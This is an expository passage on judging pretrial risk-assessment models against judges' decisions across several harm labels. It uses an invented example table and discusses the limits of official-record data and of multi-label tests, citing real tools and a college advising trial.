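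In the invented example in the table below, judges and two models each release 800 of 1,000 defendants. We assume that an experiment has shown what would happen under each method.

| Events among the 800 released | Judges | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hearings | 120 | 100 | 96 |
| New arrests of any kind | 160 | 140 | 136 |
| Arrests for violence | 24 | 20 | 22 |
| Serious injuries to others in hospital records | 30 | 27 | 36 |

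Model A does better than the judges on every label, so the court can prefer it without agreeing on how much each label matters. If the four labels have weights w₁ to w₄, the reduction in total harm is:

20w₁ + 20w₂ + 4w₃ + 3w₄

This is positive whatever the weights are, as long as none is negative and at least one is above zero.

Model B reduces missed hearings and both kinds of arrest by nearly as much as Model A or more, but 6 more people are seriously injured than under the judges' decisions. Its releases may include violent people whose victims don't call the police. For a court that cared only about serious injuries and new arrests of any kind, Model B would be better than the judges only if an injury were less than four times as bad as an arrest, since it results in 6 more injuries and 24 fewer arrests. To decide whether that is so, the parties would have to return to their argument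 about what danger means.

A model can also pass this test too easily if the labels all come from official records. Model B would have beaten the judges on every label if the table had included only those from courts and police. The New York study has this weakness. Its model did well on missed court dates and every category of crime examined, but those outcomes were all taken from such records. The result would be much more convincing if hospital data or surveys of victims supported it.

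The test can also be too strict. Suppose a model is better on four labels, and each estimate has an 80 percent chance of pointing in the right direction. If the errors are independent, all four will do so only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). A court should therefore look for clear evidence that a model does worse on some label, not reject it over one slightly unfavorable number. By that standard, the increase in reports from educators is weak evidence against the Colorado tool. All six kinds of hospital visit became less common, though none of those changes was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

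People can also keep adding labels until the model fails on one. They should have to justify each one, but some will have good reasons. A judge who thinks young people deserve leniency could reasonably ask how many people under 23 go to prison, and strict use of the Virginia tool would do worse on that label.

The test will rarely settle disputes about merit, because a college that admits the applicants who would know the most at graduation may turn away some who would learn more. Comparisons are easier when a college is choosing whom to help. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which an advising program that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Wisconsin's system for predicting which students would drop out, by contrast, seems to have had little or no effect. Students and colleges both want more students to graduate,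 so graduation is a fair measure of whether the help worked, though it would be a poor measure of who deserved a place.

A model that passes the test on every label still meets only McGarry's standard. In the example, the judges and Model A each select 200 people to jail. The table shows that Model A's selection is better, but not that any of the 200 is dangerous enough to jail.
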